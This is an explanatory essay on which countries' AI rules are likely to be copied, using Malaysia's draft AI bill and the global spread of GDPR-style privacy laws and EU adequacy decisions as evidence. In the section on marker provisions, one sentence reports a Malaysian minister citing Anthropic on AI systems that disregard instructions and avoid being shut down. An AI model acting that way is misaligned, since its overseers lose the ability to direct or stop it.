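# Which Jurisdictions' AI Rules Are Likely to Be Copied Worldwide

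## What it means for a country's AI rules to spread

Malaysia, which has so far relied on voluntary guidelines, is drafting its first general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Its National AI Office published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill in July 2026, and the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expects to bring the bill to parliament early in 2027, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The drafters have four obvious models to borrow from. The European Union (EU) has one law for AI in all sectors. The United States has no such national law and combines federal executive action with state laws. China writes separate binding rules for particular technologies. India has so far relied on guidelines and existing laws. Malaysia can draw on more than one of these models, and the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) reports that the National AI Office has asked the public which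 international best practices it should consider.

Political scientists call it diffusion when one jurisdiction's adoption of a rule makes others more likely to adopt it. The best-known case in technology law is privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of personal data, began to apply in 2018. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Ben Crum (2025) names the privacy laws of California and Brazil as notable examples of its influence. EU governments hoped to repeat this with AI, and when they approved the EU AI Act in 2024, they announced that it could set a global standard. Whether it has done so depends partly on what counts as spreading.

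### Copying in law, copying by companies, and reach

The clearest case is adoption in law, in which a legislature or ministry writes another country's rule into its own law or regulations. Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill would do some of this. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026), the bill would sort AI systems into three tiers of risk, prohibit the top tier and put the heaviest continuing duties on the middle one. It would apply to systems "placed on the market or put into service" in Malaysia, wording similar to that of the EU AI Act. If parliament passes the bill, Malaysian officials will enforce rules that resemble the EU's.

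A country's AI rules can spread through company practice without another country passing a law. For example, a software company might redesign a product to meet EU rules, then sell the same version in Malaysia to avoid maintaining two. Malaysian customers would get the European protection, but only for as long as the company found this convenient, and no Malaysian authority could enforce it.

Extraterritorial scope is a law's application to companies outside the territory when their products or effects reach it. This isn't copying, because other countries' laws don't change. A firm in Kuala Lumpur that sells a CV-sorting tool to a German employer comes under the EU AI Act for that sale, but it may still sell an unmodified version in Malaysia. A government can, however, copy the clause that gives a law this kind of reach. Malaysia's proposal has such a clause, which would cover deployers established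 in Malaysia wherever the system's servers are, and foreign systems put on sale in the country. The clause may well be borrowed, but the EU's power over Malaysian exporters is no evidence of that. Copying the wording also doesn't give Malaysia the same power. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* points out that the EU has a huge market behind its demands on foreign companies, and doubts that Malaysia could enforce similar ones.

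People often run all of this together under the name "Brussels Effect", meaning the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. Lawyers call the spread *de jure* when it happens through other countries' laws and *de facto* when it happens through company practice. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, finds this usage too loose and distinguishes four effects:

1. EU law applies directly to people and companies abroad, as both the GDPR and the AI Act do in some circumstances.
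2. Foreign legislatures copy significant parts of an EU law. Greenleaf's example for AI is Chile.
3. Companies voluntarily extend EU rules to their operations worldwide. This is what Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the phrase, mainly had in mind.
4. EU standards find their way into an international agreement or technical standard, and other countries then put that agreement or standard into their own law. Here the copying happens at one remove.

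It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these effects for evidence of another. When a European regulator fines an American company under the GDPR, this shows that EU law reaches foreign companies, but it gives no reason to think that any other government wants a GDPR. The GDPR's best-documented success is its adoption by foreign legislatures, which Greenleaf distinguishes from the market-driven effect that made Bradford's phrase famous.

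### Why anyone takes up a foreign rule

Greenleaf calls any copying by legislatures "emulation", whatever the motive. Researchers who study policy diffusion use the word more narrowly, to mean copying a rule because of who has it, or because it has come to be seen as the norm, without waiting to see how it works. Brazil passed a privacy law modelled on the GDPR in August 2018, less than three months after the GDPR began to apply and well before anyone could judge its results.

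Learning means adopting a rule after observing its results elsewhere. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a large breach because a Californian law made companies tell people about data breaches. Many other US states then passed similar laws.

Trade leverage means using trade benefits or penalties to get another government to adopt a rule or refrain from adopting one. For example, Japan added stricter protections for data arriving from Europe to obtain an adequacy decision from the EU in 2019. The EU issues such a decision when it finds that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there without further safeguards.

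The market access effect first affects companies, which follow a large market's rules to sell there and sometimes apply them everywhere. According to Crum, Apple and Google adopted GDPR standards for their global business.

Usually more than one mechanism is at work. Brazil had a commercial reason to please the EU as well as a model to admire, and the text of its law doesn't show which mattered more. The difference matters for forecasting because the mechanisms fail under different conditions. A government that copies the EU out of respect may go ahead whatever happens in Europe, while one that is waiting for results will notice if the EU postpones or softens its own rules. Leverage works only as long as the benefit or threat lasts. The market access effect depends on conditions that Bradford set out, including how much it costs a company to keep a separate version for the EU.

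Crum thinks AI rules will spread mainly through learning. He draws on the theory of experimentalist governance, in which independent regulators facing the same uncertain problem watch one another's results and copy selectively. On this view, the EU AI Act is one source among several, and the EU will also borrow from others. His main reason is that the GDPR dealt with fairly well understood privacy harms that already had a body of law, whereas nobody yet knows which instruments work for AI. His argument is plausible, but he made it in 2025, when he judged it too early to measure the Act's influence abroad, and he based it on the nature of the technology and the Act's wording.

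### The four approaches in December 2026

The EU AI Act came into force in 2024 and covers AI in every sector. It sorts systems into four levels of risk (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). Spam filters carry no specific duties. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine. High-risk systems are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit. Their makers must assess and document them before sale, keep activity logs and meet standards of accuracy and security, though the EU has postponed these duties until late 2027 at the earliest. The Act bans some systems, including manipulative ones and those that generate non-consensual sexual images. Fines for using a banned system run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose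 AI models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

The United States has no comprehensive national AI law and no single federal AI regulator. Chee reports that the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard" based on existing agencies and industry standards, and that states with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal money under an executive order. Federal testers examine some new models before release under voluntary agreements with companies. Export controls, by contrast, are mandatory. The Commerce Department decides which foreign buyers may have the most advanced AI chips, which gives it some say over who can train large models. States also continue to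 pass their own AI laws. California, for example, requires the largest frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models, which the law identifies by computing power and revenue) to publish their safety plans. A country that copies "the American approach" could therefore be following either of two opposing policies, the White House's reluctance to regulate or California's duties for developers.

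China has no single AI law either, but it has many binding rules. Its main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, uses separate measures for generative AI, labelling and other matters as they come up. Providers must register a service before launch if regulators think it could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Training data must come from legal sources, developers need consent to train on personal information, and generators may not produce banned content, which ranges from pornography to anything that endangers national security. According to Chee, AI companion apps must remind users that they aren't talking to a person, make them take breaks and set time limits for minors. Ashurst's *Asia* contrasts this prescriptive, technology-by-technology approach with the voluntary guidance that Singapore and Hong Kong prefer.

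A country that copies India's approach to AI now may be copying something India is about to change. India's AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, set out seven principles and reject a separate AI statute. They rely instead on the country's data protection and information technology acts and on sector regulators such as the central bank. The new bodies that accompany the guidelines are advisory, according to CyberPeace. Officials call this approach "light touch", but that doesn't describe the February 2026 amendment to the rules for online platforms, which must now take down AI-generated content within three hours once a court or competent authority flags it. In July, the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said it was probably time to look at separate legislation, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). In October,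 the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that AI's risks now warrant a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports. He had promised a consultation paper by early November, but it had not appeared by December 6, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

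### Marker provisions

A marker provision is a feature distinctive enough of one approach that finding it in another country's laws suggests borrowing. Much of what people cite as evidence of influence is not that distinctive. The EU, China and India all have rules on labelling AI-generated content, for instance, so a bare duty to label doesn't show which of them, if any, another country borrowed from.

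| Approach | Marker provisions | Similar feature, too common to count |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A cross-sector AI statute; a list of banned uses; duties before sale for high-risk systems; separate duties for general-purpose AI models; fines tied to turnover | A promise to regulate "according to risk" |
| United States | Published safety plans from frontier developers above a computing and revenue threshold; voluntary government testing before release; export licences for AI chips; a national policy of overriding local AI laws | Voluntary guidance for industry |
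| China | A separate regulation for each technology; registration before launch for services that could shape public opinion; a list of content that generators may not produce; compulsory breaks and minors' time limits in companion apps | A general duty to label AI-generated content |
| India | An official decision to rely on existing law in place of an AI statute; national principles that sector regulators apply; advisory AI bodies without binding powers; removal of flagged synthetic content within three hours | A list of ethical principles |

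Some markers are easier to find than others. Most of the EU and Chinese markers are pieces of legal text. India's approach and the federal half of the American one consist largely of not passing certain laws, which leaves little trace. A country without an AI statute may be following India or yielding to American pressure, or it may not have got round to passing one. For such countries, the evidence has to come from the reasons officials give.

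Even where the text is clear, a marker only suggests borrowing, because two governments with the same problem can arrive at the same rule independently. Malaysia's minister told parliament in November that the government was working on mandatory responses to risks such as children's emotional dependence on AI companions, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). China has the same concern and may have influenced Malaysia, but the White House also wants protections for minors on AI platforms, and Malaysian parents can worry about their children without a foreign regulator's prompting. A month earlier, the same minister had defended the bill by citing the American developer Anthropic on AI systems that disregard instructions and avoid being shut down, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi,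 penyalahgunaan identiti*. So part of the case for a Malaysian law came directly from a company's reports about AI systems rather than from a foreign statute.

### Whole laws or single provisions

One law can carry markers of several approaches, because drafters work clause by clause and the four approaches mostly regulate different things. The EU mainly regulates how a system is used, California's frontier law regulates developers, and many of the Chinese rules regulate content and services. A single act could ban manipulative AI, make large developers publish safety plans and impose time limits on companion apps without contradiction. Mixtures appear even in places not known for following the EU. Mayer Brown's *Global Privacy Watchlist* (2026) describes a Texas law, in force since January 2026, against a list of AI practices that includes manipulating behaviour and social scoring (rating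 people on their conduct), both of which the EU AI Act also bans.

Malaysia's proposal shows how much the method of counting matters, since it has one of the five EU markers on a strict count and three on a generous one. It clearly has the cross-sector statute. It also has a prohibited tier, but defines it by intention to cause harm rather than by a list of banned uses. It would require developers and deployers of high-risk systems to assess risks, keep documentation and provide human oversight, but without the EU's detailed checks before sale. The summaries by Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim & Partners include no separate duties for general-purpose models and no fines tied to turnover. CyberPeace calls the resemblance to the EU Act "more skeletal than skin deep", which seems about right. As in India, existing sector regulators would apply the national principles in their own fields, but under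 a central authority with enforcement powers that India's advisory bodies lack.

In a hypothetical group of ten countries with new AI laws, two reproduce the EU Act nearly whole, and the other eight take only its list of banned uses. Six of those eight also take China's registration rule. Counting whole laws gives the EU two followers and China none, which suggests that neither approach has spread far. Counting countries that borrowed any provision gives the EU ten and China six. Both counts are accurate, but the first misses most of the borrowing, and the second treats a country that copied one clause as if it had adopted the whole system of assessments and penalties around it.

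The result also depends on when the count is made. The lawyer William Simpson, in *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, describes the EU AI Act as a high-water mark for comprehensive legislation and sees a more recent trend towards lighter limits. In 2024, the leading American example of EU-style rules would have been Colorado's new law on "high-risk" AI systems. The state has since replaced that law with a narrower one that uses the term "automated decision-making technology" instead of "high-risk".

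## What counts and texts show about the copying of privacy laws

Privacy laws have been spreading for more than fifty years, so they give a much longer record of copying than AI laws do. Sweden enacted the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf's *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws* (2025). That is an average of 3.3 new countries a year since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020.

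The faster pace could mean that the GDPR set off a wave of copying, or that each government noticed separately that its citizens had moved their lives online. The contents of the new laws are better evidence. In 2019 and 2020, thirteen countries passed their first privacy law and another thirteen updated theirs. The GDPR influenced almost all of these laws, according to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In *Now 157 Countries* (2022), Greenleaf judged that the GDPR had also substantially influenced most of the first privacy laws that twelve more countries passed in 2021. Lawyers make such judgements by looking for features typical of the GDPR. Greenleaf found several in Thailand's law, including the right to data portability (taking one's data from one service to another), according to *The European model* by CNIL, the French data protection regulator.

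### Why the counts disagree

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) counted 144 countries at about the same time, 28 fewer than Greenleaf. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* describes a directory of comprehensive national laws. The directory therefore excludes countries such as the United States, which relies on state laws and sector-specific federal laws. The title also refers to laws in effect, whereas Greenleaf counts enacted laws. These two differences probably explain most of the gap.

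The choice of series changes the apparent speed as well as the total. The IAPP's directory grew from 120 countries in 2017 to 137 in 2024, according to Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer's *Identifying global privacy laws, relevant DPAs*. That is about 2.4 a year, less than half of Greenleaf's recent rate. A later update lists 179 of 240 jurisdictions as having "data protection frameworks", according to Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. Much of the apparent growth from the earlier 144 is probably a change of definition, because 240 is more than the number of sovereign states, so the IAPP must now be counting territories too.

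Counting new countries is also becoming less useful. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf found twelve countries with first laws in 2023 and 2024, but concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more. Malaysia's recent amendments, for example, add nothing to the total because the country already had a privacy law. Yet they introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, new rules on sending data abroad and a duty to appoint data protection officers. All of these align with the GDPR, according to Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey. Peru's revision set a 48-hour reporting deadline, which is stricter than the EU's.

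### Open, conditional and control models

Ferracane and van der Marel (2025), in *Governing personal data and trade in digital services*, sorted 143 countries into three groups by their rules on sending personal data abroad. Under the open model, companies may send data abroad freely or under voluntary industry standards, and answer for misuse afterwards. Under the conditional model, they must first meet a legal condition, such as having the person's consent, a standard contract or an official finding that the destination protects data well enough. Under the control model, governments ban sending data abroad, require companies to process it locally or decide case by case whether to allow a transfer. The central markets of the three groups are the United States (open), the EU (conditional) and China (control).

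*Regulating personal data* (2021), an earlier paper by the two economists, classified the 2019 rules of 116 countries. For transfers abroad, 66 countries (57%) followed the conditional model, 38 (33%) the open model and 12 (10%) the control model. The conditional model had a larger lead in rules for handling data at home, with 75 countries against 29 for the open model and 12 for the control model. Twenty-four countries used one model for transfers and another for domestic handling. Canada and Mexico let data leave freely but had European-style rules for its use at home, while Ukraine and Tunisia combined European-style domestic rules with strict control of transfers.

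The EU's lead comes largely from its own member states, which share one law. When ECIPE's *Regulating the Globalization of Data* (2021), a policy brief from a Brussels think tank, counts the EU as a single entity, the share of countries with the EU's approach to transfers falls to 44%, against 42% for the American approach. However, the American group includes countries with no rules on transfers. Some of those governments preferred openness, but others hadn't legislated by 2019, so 42% overstates how many were following the United States.

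Ferracane and van der Marel found in their 2021 analysis that combining open data transfers with strong protection at home was associated with the most trade in digital services. By their figures, at most twelve of the 116 countries had that combination. This is a small reason to doubt that governments chose their rules by looking at economic results, but I would not rely on it, because governments want other things from a privacy law besides trade.

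### Measuring the distance between two texts

A country can belong to the conditional group without having copied any of the GDPR's wording, so McNicholas and Crum (2024), in *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, compared the text of the laws themselves. Edward McNicholas is a privacy lawyer, and Christopher Crum (not Ben Crum, who expects AI rules to spread through learning) is at the Oxford Internet Institute. Their results come from conference slides, and no full paper seems to have followed, so it is hard to check how they chose and translated the laws.

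They mainly used two measures, both of which run from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. Jaccard distance looks at which terms appear. If X and Y are the sets of terms in two texts:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (number of terms in both X and Y) / (number of terms in either)

Cosine distance also takes account of how often each term appears. It turns each text into a list of counts, A and B, and measures the angle between the two lists:

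Cosine distance = 1 − (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

The clauses "Consent must be freely given" and "Consent must be given in writing" share four words (consent, must, be, given) and contain seven different words in total, so the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. No word repeats within a clause, so A · B is 4 and the lengths of the lists are the square roots of 5 and 6. The cosine distance is therefore 1 − 4/5.48, or 0.27. Neither measure accounts for meaning. The phrases "report breaches" and "notify leaks" have no words in common, though they impose much the same duty.

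The numbers mean little without a scale, so McNicholas and Crum also measured pairs of texts whose relationship they already knew:

| Texts compared | Relationship | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Companies Act 1956 and British Companies Act 1948 | Known copying | 0.541 | 0.147 |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | Known influence | 0.632 | 0.162 |
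| Average pair of data protection laws | To be explained | 0.752 | 0.386 |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | Known influence | 0.768 | 0.420 |
| Italian and American rules on hearsay evidence | Known influence | 0.921 | 0.710 |
| American and German tax rules for charities | Unrelated | 0.926 | 0.795 |

The average pair of privacy laws is slightly closer in wording than the first American copyright act and its British model. The charity rules, by contrast, have little wording in common even though they deal with the same subject. The Italian evidence rules did have an American influence, but they are almost as far from their model as the unrelated texts are from each other. A short distance is therefore good evidence of a connection, but a connection can't be ruled out with much confidence when the distance is long.

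### Near-copies and the 3.5-year gap

McNicholas and Crum compared the privacy laws with two other groups of legal texts: gaming compacts (casino agreements between US states and Native American tribes) and bills of rights from countries with a shared legal origin. They counted two texts as similar if their cosine distance was below 0.2 or their Jaccard distance was below 0.69. Each cell below gives the cosine result first.

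| Group | Average distance | Similar pairs | Average years between the four most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection laws | 0.386 / 0.752 | 1.39% / 14.06% | 3.5 / 3.5 |
| Gaming compacts | 0.422 / 0.824 | 7.4% / 12.6% | 8.75 / 8.5 |
| Bills of rights | 0.604 / 0.840 | 0% / 0% | 28 / 38.5 |

The share of near-copies among privacy laws differs tenfold between the two measures, so neither figure should be used alone. Both are also shares of pairs of laws, which makes copying look rarer than it is. For example, 100 laws form 4,950 pairs. If twelve of those laws were nearly identical, they would form only 66 pairs, or 1.3%. McNicholas and Crum conclude that near-copies are more common now than ever before in the history of data protection law.

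Their argument for emulation over learning is based on timing. The most similar privacy laws are only 3.5 years apart, and a new law often produces no results in that time. For example, South Africa's president signed its privacy act in 2013, but it became fully enforceable only in 2021, according to the think tank CEPA. A government that wanted to see how the law worked would have had to wait at least eight years.

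The slides also test for what McNicholas and Crum call stasis periods, which are apparently stretches without new adoptions. Such pauses should appear if governments wait to see results before adopting a policy. Data protection spent 13.5% of its history in stasis, compared with 75.7% for gaming compacts and 52% for patient-classification systems, which hospitals use to group cases.

This is reasonable evidence that governments didn't wait to see how the law they most directly copied performed, but weaker evidence that they learned nothing. The 3.5-year figure comes from only four pairs of laws on each measure, and the ideas in two similar laws can be older than the gap between them. Two countries that legislated in 2019 and 2022 could both have studied the EU's experience since its 1995 Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor. A government can also find out within three years whether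 a neighbour's new law upset local businesses or earned an adequacy decision from the EU.

### Copying the neighbours

According to McNicholas and Crum, the laws are converging on a simplified version of the EU's rules, but regional groups of similar laws are more common than direct copying of the directive or the GDPR. For example, Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados both allow companies to process personal data "to administer justice" or to carry out a function that the law gives them. The GDPR has no separate ground for administering justice. One country may have copied the other, or both may have drawn on a regional draft or, as former British colonies, on an older British law.

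The groups are looser for single clauses, because a country can take one clause from a neighbour and another from the EU. Zambia and Zimbabwe have similar lists of grounds for processing data, but only Zambia requires an impact assessment for automated decisions with legal effect, large-scale use of sensitive data and systematic monitoring of public places. These three cases are nearly the same as the GDPR's own examples.

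The method may also understate direct borrowing from the EU. The GDPR is long, and small countries tend to want short laws. Suppose a country writes a law with 1,000 distinct phrases, all taken from a European text that has 4,000. The Jaccard distance between them is 1 − 1,000/4,000, or 0.75, which is too large to count as similar. If a neighbouring country then copies the short law in full, the distance between those two laws is zero. The method would count the neighbours' laws as similar to each other but not to the European text, although every phrase in both came from it.

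The regional pattern means that the first country in a region to legislate can greatly influence its neighbours, which may copy its own choices and omissions as well as what it took from the EU. The same could happen with AI statutes.

### Copying, common sources and coincidence

Two laws can resemble each other because one copied the other or because both copied a third text. One possible source is the privacy guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), revised in 2013, which set out eight basic principles, including limits on collection, security safeguards and accountability. Another is the Council of Europe's Convention 108, whose rules also spread to countries outside the Council. A duty to keep data secure in a new law is therefore weak evidence of the EU's influence.

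Shared problems can also produce similar laws. Apacible-Bernardo and Fischer note that recent legislation in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa could result from the GDPR or from a worldwide recognition that people need protection online. California, for example, required breach notification long before the GDPR, and the OECD added it to its guidelines in 2013, so the duty alone isn't evidence of European influence. Malaysia's 72-hour deadline for notification is much better evidence, because governments are unlikely to choose that number independently.

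Independent drafting is the least convincing explanation for the most similar texts. The American and German charity rules suggest that legislators who work separately end up with very different wording. But they are only one pair, and they are in different languages. A reliable baseline would need many pairs of laws on one subject, in the same language, from countries that had no common model.

To separate these explanations, a study would combine several kinds of evidence. It could first check whether features that the GDPR introduced, such as data portability, were rare in foreign laws before the EU published its text and common afterwards. It could then compare countries by their exposure to a possible model through trade, language or a shared border. If copying drove adoption, the most exposed countries should legislate first and copy more of the model's wording, whereas if a worldwide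 problem drove it, exposure should make little difference to the timing.

Researchers could trace a law's source the way scholars trace old manuscripts, by looking for shared departures from the original. If two laws share an odd clause that the GDPR lacks, probably one drew on the other or both drew on a third text. Drafting records can settle some cases directly. In Brazil, discussions of the initial bill cited the GDPR as a model, according to CEPA.

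Distinguishing emulation from learning requires looking at clauses that worked badly. Switzerland, for example, dropped its public register of organisations that handle personal data because it found the system inefficient. If other countries then stopped copying such registers, they were probably learning, whereas emulation would better explain continued copying.

### Copied text and weak enforcement

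Even a faithful copy of a privacy law may change little in practice. Peer Sonnenberg, a legal researcher at the University of Passau, studied eight jurisdictions for the Bavarian research institute bidt: Brazil, California, China, Germany, Ghana, Japan, Switzerland and the United States as a whole. *A Regulatory Clustering of Privacy Laws* (2024) ranks them on 24 legal instruments, from consent requirements to breach notices, by how much each instrument restricts data handling or makes it more expensive. It ranks enforcement separately, covering both the powers authorities have and how they use them.

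Sonnenberg reports that the privacy laws of Ghana and Brazil are the closest to the GDPR and the least enforced. At the time of the study, Brazil's largest fine was about $3,000, while European authorities had issued around 500 final orders for fines. Ghana's data protection authority had done almost no enforcement before late 2023.

"Closest" here refers more to the general approach than to strictness. Like the GDPR, Ghana's law forbids processing personal data unless the law specifically permits it, but Ghana came only sixth of the eight for strictness. Brazil came third, just behind Germany. Ghana's law also has rules that the GDPR lacks, such as a ban on buying and selling other people's data. Sonnenberg doesn't claim that EU law caused any of these similarities, and warns that people trained in European law may be too ready to see the GDPR elsewhere.

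Sonnenberg suggests that a transplanted system is harder to enforce, but eight cases are too few to establish this, and some are evidence against it. China's law also takes the GDPR's restrictive approach, yet China ranked first for enforcement. Switzerland kept more of its own design and still ranked only just above Brazil, partly because it relies on criminal prosecutors instead of fines from its regulator. Brazil's authority dates from 2020, and inexperience and a shortage of resources may explain its weak enforcement better than the foreign origin of its law.

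McNicholas and Crum predict that laws adopted under economic pressure will be the most similar to the EU's and the least effective. A government that passes a law to satisfy a trading partner has less reason to fund a regulator afterwards. Many laws lack effective regulators. CEPA reports that Indonesia passed a law much like the GDPR in 2022 but still had no supervisory body in mid-2025, and that Zambia's law has European wording but no fines or independent authority.

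*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) tested what internet users get from privacy laws by visiting popular websites from ten places. Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa all require users to opt in to tracking, as the EU does, but the paper rated enforcement in all four as low. Only Germany and Spain rated high. Across the EU, regulators had imposed 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, on companies that processed data without a sufficient legal basis. On 525 sites, visitors from Germany and Spain encountered 50.5% fewer connections to trackers than visitors from elsewhere, according to Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*. That headline slightly overstates the finding, because the two countries with strong enforcement are also the only two under the GDPR. Comparing EU members that enforce the GDPR more and less strictly would show how much of the reduction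 comes from enforcement.

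## What trade leverage has achieved

McNicholas and Crum's prediction about laws passed under economic pressure rests on the assumption that such pressure gets laws passed. In privacy, the main source of pressure is the adequacy decision, which spares a whole country's companies the paperwork of handling European data.

### How a country gets an adequacy decision

The EU can offer this reward because it restricts transfers of personal data in the first place. Since the 1995 directive, EU law has let companies send personal data abroad only if it will have enough protection there, and regulators can block other transfers. Paul Schwartz calls this a "data embargo power" in *Global Data Privacy* (2019). A company in a country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data, but it needs each person's consent, a standard contract drafted by the European Commission, or, for transfers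 inside a multinational, internal rules that regulators have approved. Companies must redraft the contracts whenever they change how they process the data, according to *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023). Much of the cost is the same for small and large companies, so small companies have the most to gain from avoiding it.

A government that wants to free its companies from all this goes through roughly five steps:

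1. It brings its privacy law closer to the EU's and sets up an independent regulator.
2. It persuades the Commission to open talks. The Commission has discretion here and considers the political relationship as well as the law.
3. The Commission examines the country's legislation, enforcement, courts, human rights record and treaties, and how far public authorities can get at the data. It may ask for further changes.
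4. The Commission publishes a draft decision. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, gives an opinion. Representatives of the member states then approve the draft, and the commissioners adopt it.
5. The Commission reviews the decision periodically and can withdraw it. The EU's Court of Justice can also strike it down.

The EU's standard for data protection abroad has risen. Before 1995, many member states demanded "equivalent" protection, and the directive's drafters chose "adequate" as a compromise. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent".

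Brazil had a GDPR-style law for more than seven years before the EU recognised its data protection rules. The formal procedure was quick. The Commission began it in September 2025, and the two sides recognised each other's rules on 26 and 27 January 2026, according to Kanstinger (2026), in *EU and Brazil Mutually Recognise Data Protection Standards*. Duball, in *Brazil, EU finalize adequacy agreement*, counts 16 other adequacy decisions and describes Brazil's as part of a broader free trade partnership between the EU and Latin American countries. That is few compared with the 172 countries that Greenleaf counts with privacy laws. Most governments that copied the EU have never received an adequacy decision, though some may have copied in the hope of one.

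### What the decision is worth

The best estimate of the reward is in *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (2026), by Ferracane, Hoekman, van der Marel and Santi. They studied the 14 decisions that the EU issued between 2000 and 2020, using a gravity model. Economists borrowed the name from physics, because two countries tend to trade more the larger their economies are and the closer they are to each other:

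trade between A and B ≈ constant × (size of A × size of B) / distance

Current versions of the model account for each country's good and bad years in each industry and for the usual level of trade between each pair of countries, so they don't need to measure size and distance directly. If the EU and Israel traded more in digital goods and services after Israel's 2011 adequacy decision, and their other trade didn't grow to match, the model attributes the difference to adequacy. "Digital" here mainly means telecommunications, IT services, publishing, broadcasting and electronic equipment.

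On this measure, adequacy raised digital trade between the EU and its partners by 7–9% relative to non-digital trade. Countries with adequacy status also traded more with one another, but only if the United States is counted among them. Ferracane and colleagues' 2025 manuscript of the paper breaks the results down further. The model's coefficients can be converted to percentages, so a coefficient of 0.083 means an increase of e^0.083 − 1, or 8.7%.

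| Trading partners | Change in digital trade | Change relative to non-digital trade |
|---|---|---|
| EU and adequate countries other than the US | 2.3% (could be chance) | 8.7% |
| EU and US | 8.1% | 8.4% (weaker evidence) |
| Adequate countries other than the US, with one another | −3.8% (could be chance) | 3.1% (could be chance) |
| US and other adequate countries | 8.3% | 8.9% |

So for countries other than the United States, the gain appears only when digital trade is compared with non-digital trade. Both columns can be right. If a country's digital trade with the EU rose by 2% while its other trade with the EU fell by 6%, the relative gain would be about 8.5%. A trade minister would find that less impressive than an 8.5% rise in digital exports.

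The evidence for these countries is also thinner than a count of 14 decisions suggests. The trade data leave out Uruguay and five very small territories, and two of the decisions concern the United States. The other six cover Argentina, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland, and Japan received its decision only a year before the data end. The relative gain between the EU and its partners also disappears under a broader definition of digital trade, possibly because that definition includes industries that depend less on personal data.

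Some countries seem to have gained much more than the average. *International Regulatory Cooperation and Services Trade* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that adequacy increased exports of digitally deliverable services to other adequate countries by around 28% for Argentina and 11% for Uruguay. The full effect could take five years or more to appear. The 2023 working paper traced Argentina's gain to trade with the United States, but New Zealand's to trade with other adequate countries.

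The United States, the country that matters most to these results, never passed an equivalent of the GDPR. Instead, in 2000 the EU accepted Safe Harbor, a scheme under which American companies could volunteer to follow a set of privacy principles, and more than 4,500 did. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2015 because it did too little to limit American authorities' access to Europeans' data. Its successor, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 until the court struck it down in 2020. A third scheme followed in 2023. Adequacy is therefore a poorly targeted reward for copying EU law, since the United States obtained it three times without a comprehensive national privacy law and many countries with laws modelled on the GDPR don't have it.

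### Bargaining with Japan and the United States

Schwartz tested the view that the EU uses the size of its market to dictate privacy rules to the world, and found that it bargains instead. The adequacy requirement gave the EU leverage in negotiations, but its negotiators accepted different arrangements from different partners.

Japan followed the ordinary route to EU recognition. As late as 2014, Greenleaf dismissed its privacy law as "ritual observances". In 2015 Japan amended the law to widen the definition of sensitive data, strengthen individual rights, restrict transfers abroad and give its privacy regulator more enforcement power. Talks with the EU began in January 2017 and ended with mutual recognition in January 2019. During the talks, Japan's regulator issued binding supplementary rules, some of which protect only data from the EU. Under one of them, information about a person's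 sex life, sexual orientation or trade union membership counts as sensitive if it comes from the EU, but not if it is collected in Japan.

The changes in Japan that most clearly came from the negotiations consisted partly of special rules for Europeans. Those rules met the EU's aim of protecting Europeans' data, but they represent a much smaller spread of EU rules than the 2015 amendments, which apply to everyone in Japan.

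Japan and the United States are two of the world's largest economies, and the EU may well be less accommodating with small ones. But the Commission seems to have been lenient with other countries too. *EU adequacy assessments*, a 2025 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, examines successful and unsuccessful assessments under the directive and the GDPR. It concludes that the Commission took trade into account and so approved some countries that fell short of EU standards. The criteria have since become stricter, but the Commission still applies them inconsistently.

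The Commission has also been reluctant to withdraw adequacy decisions. Privacy Laws & Business' *Global data privacy 2025* reports that in January 2024 it finished reviewing 11 decisions from before the GDPR and kept all of them. The court, not the Commission, ended the two American schemes. A government that already has adequacy therefore has less reason to keep up with changes in EU law than the threat of withdrawal might suggest.

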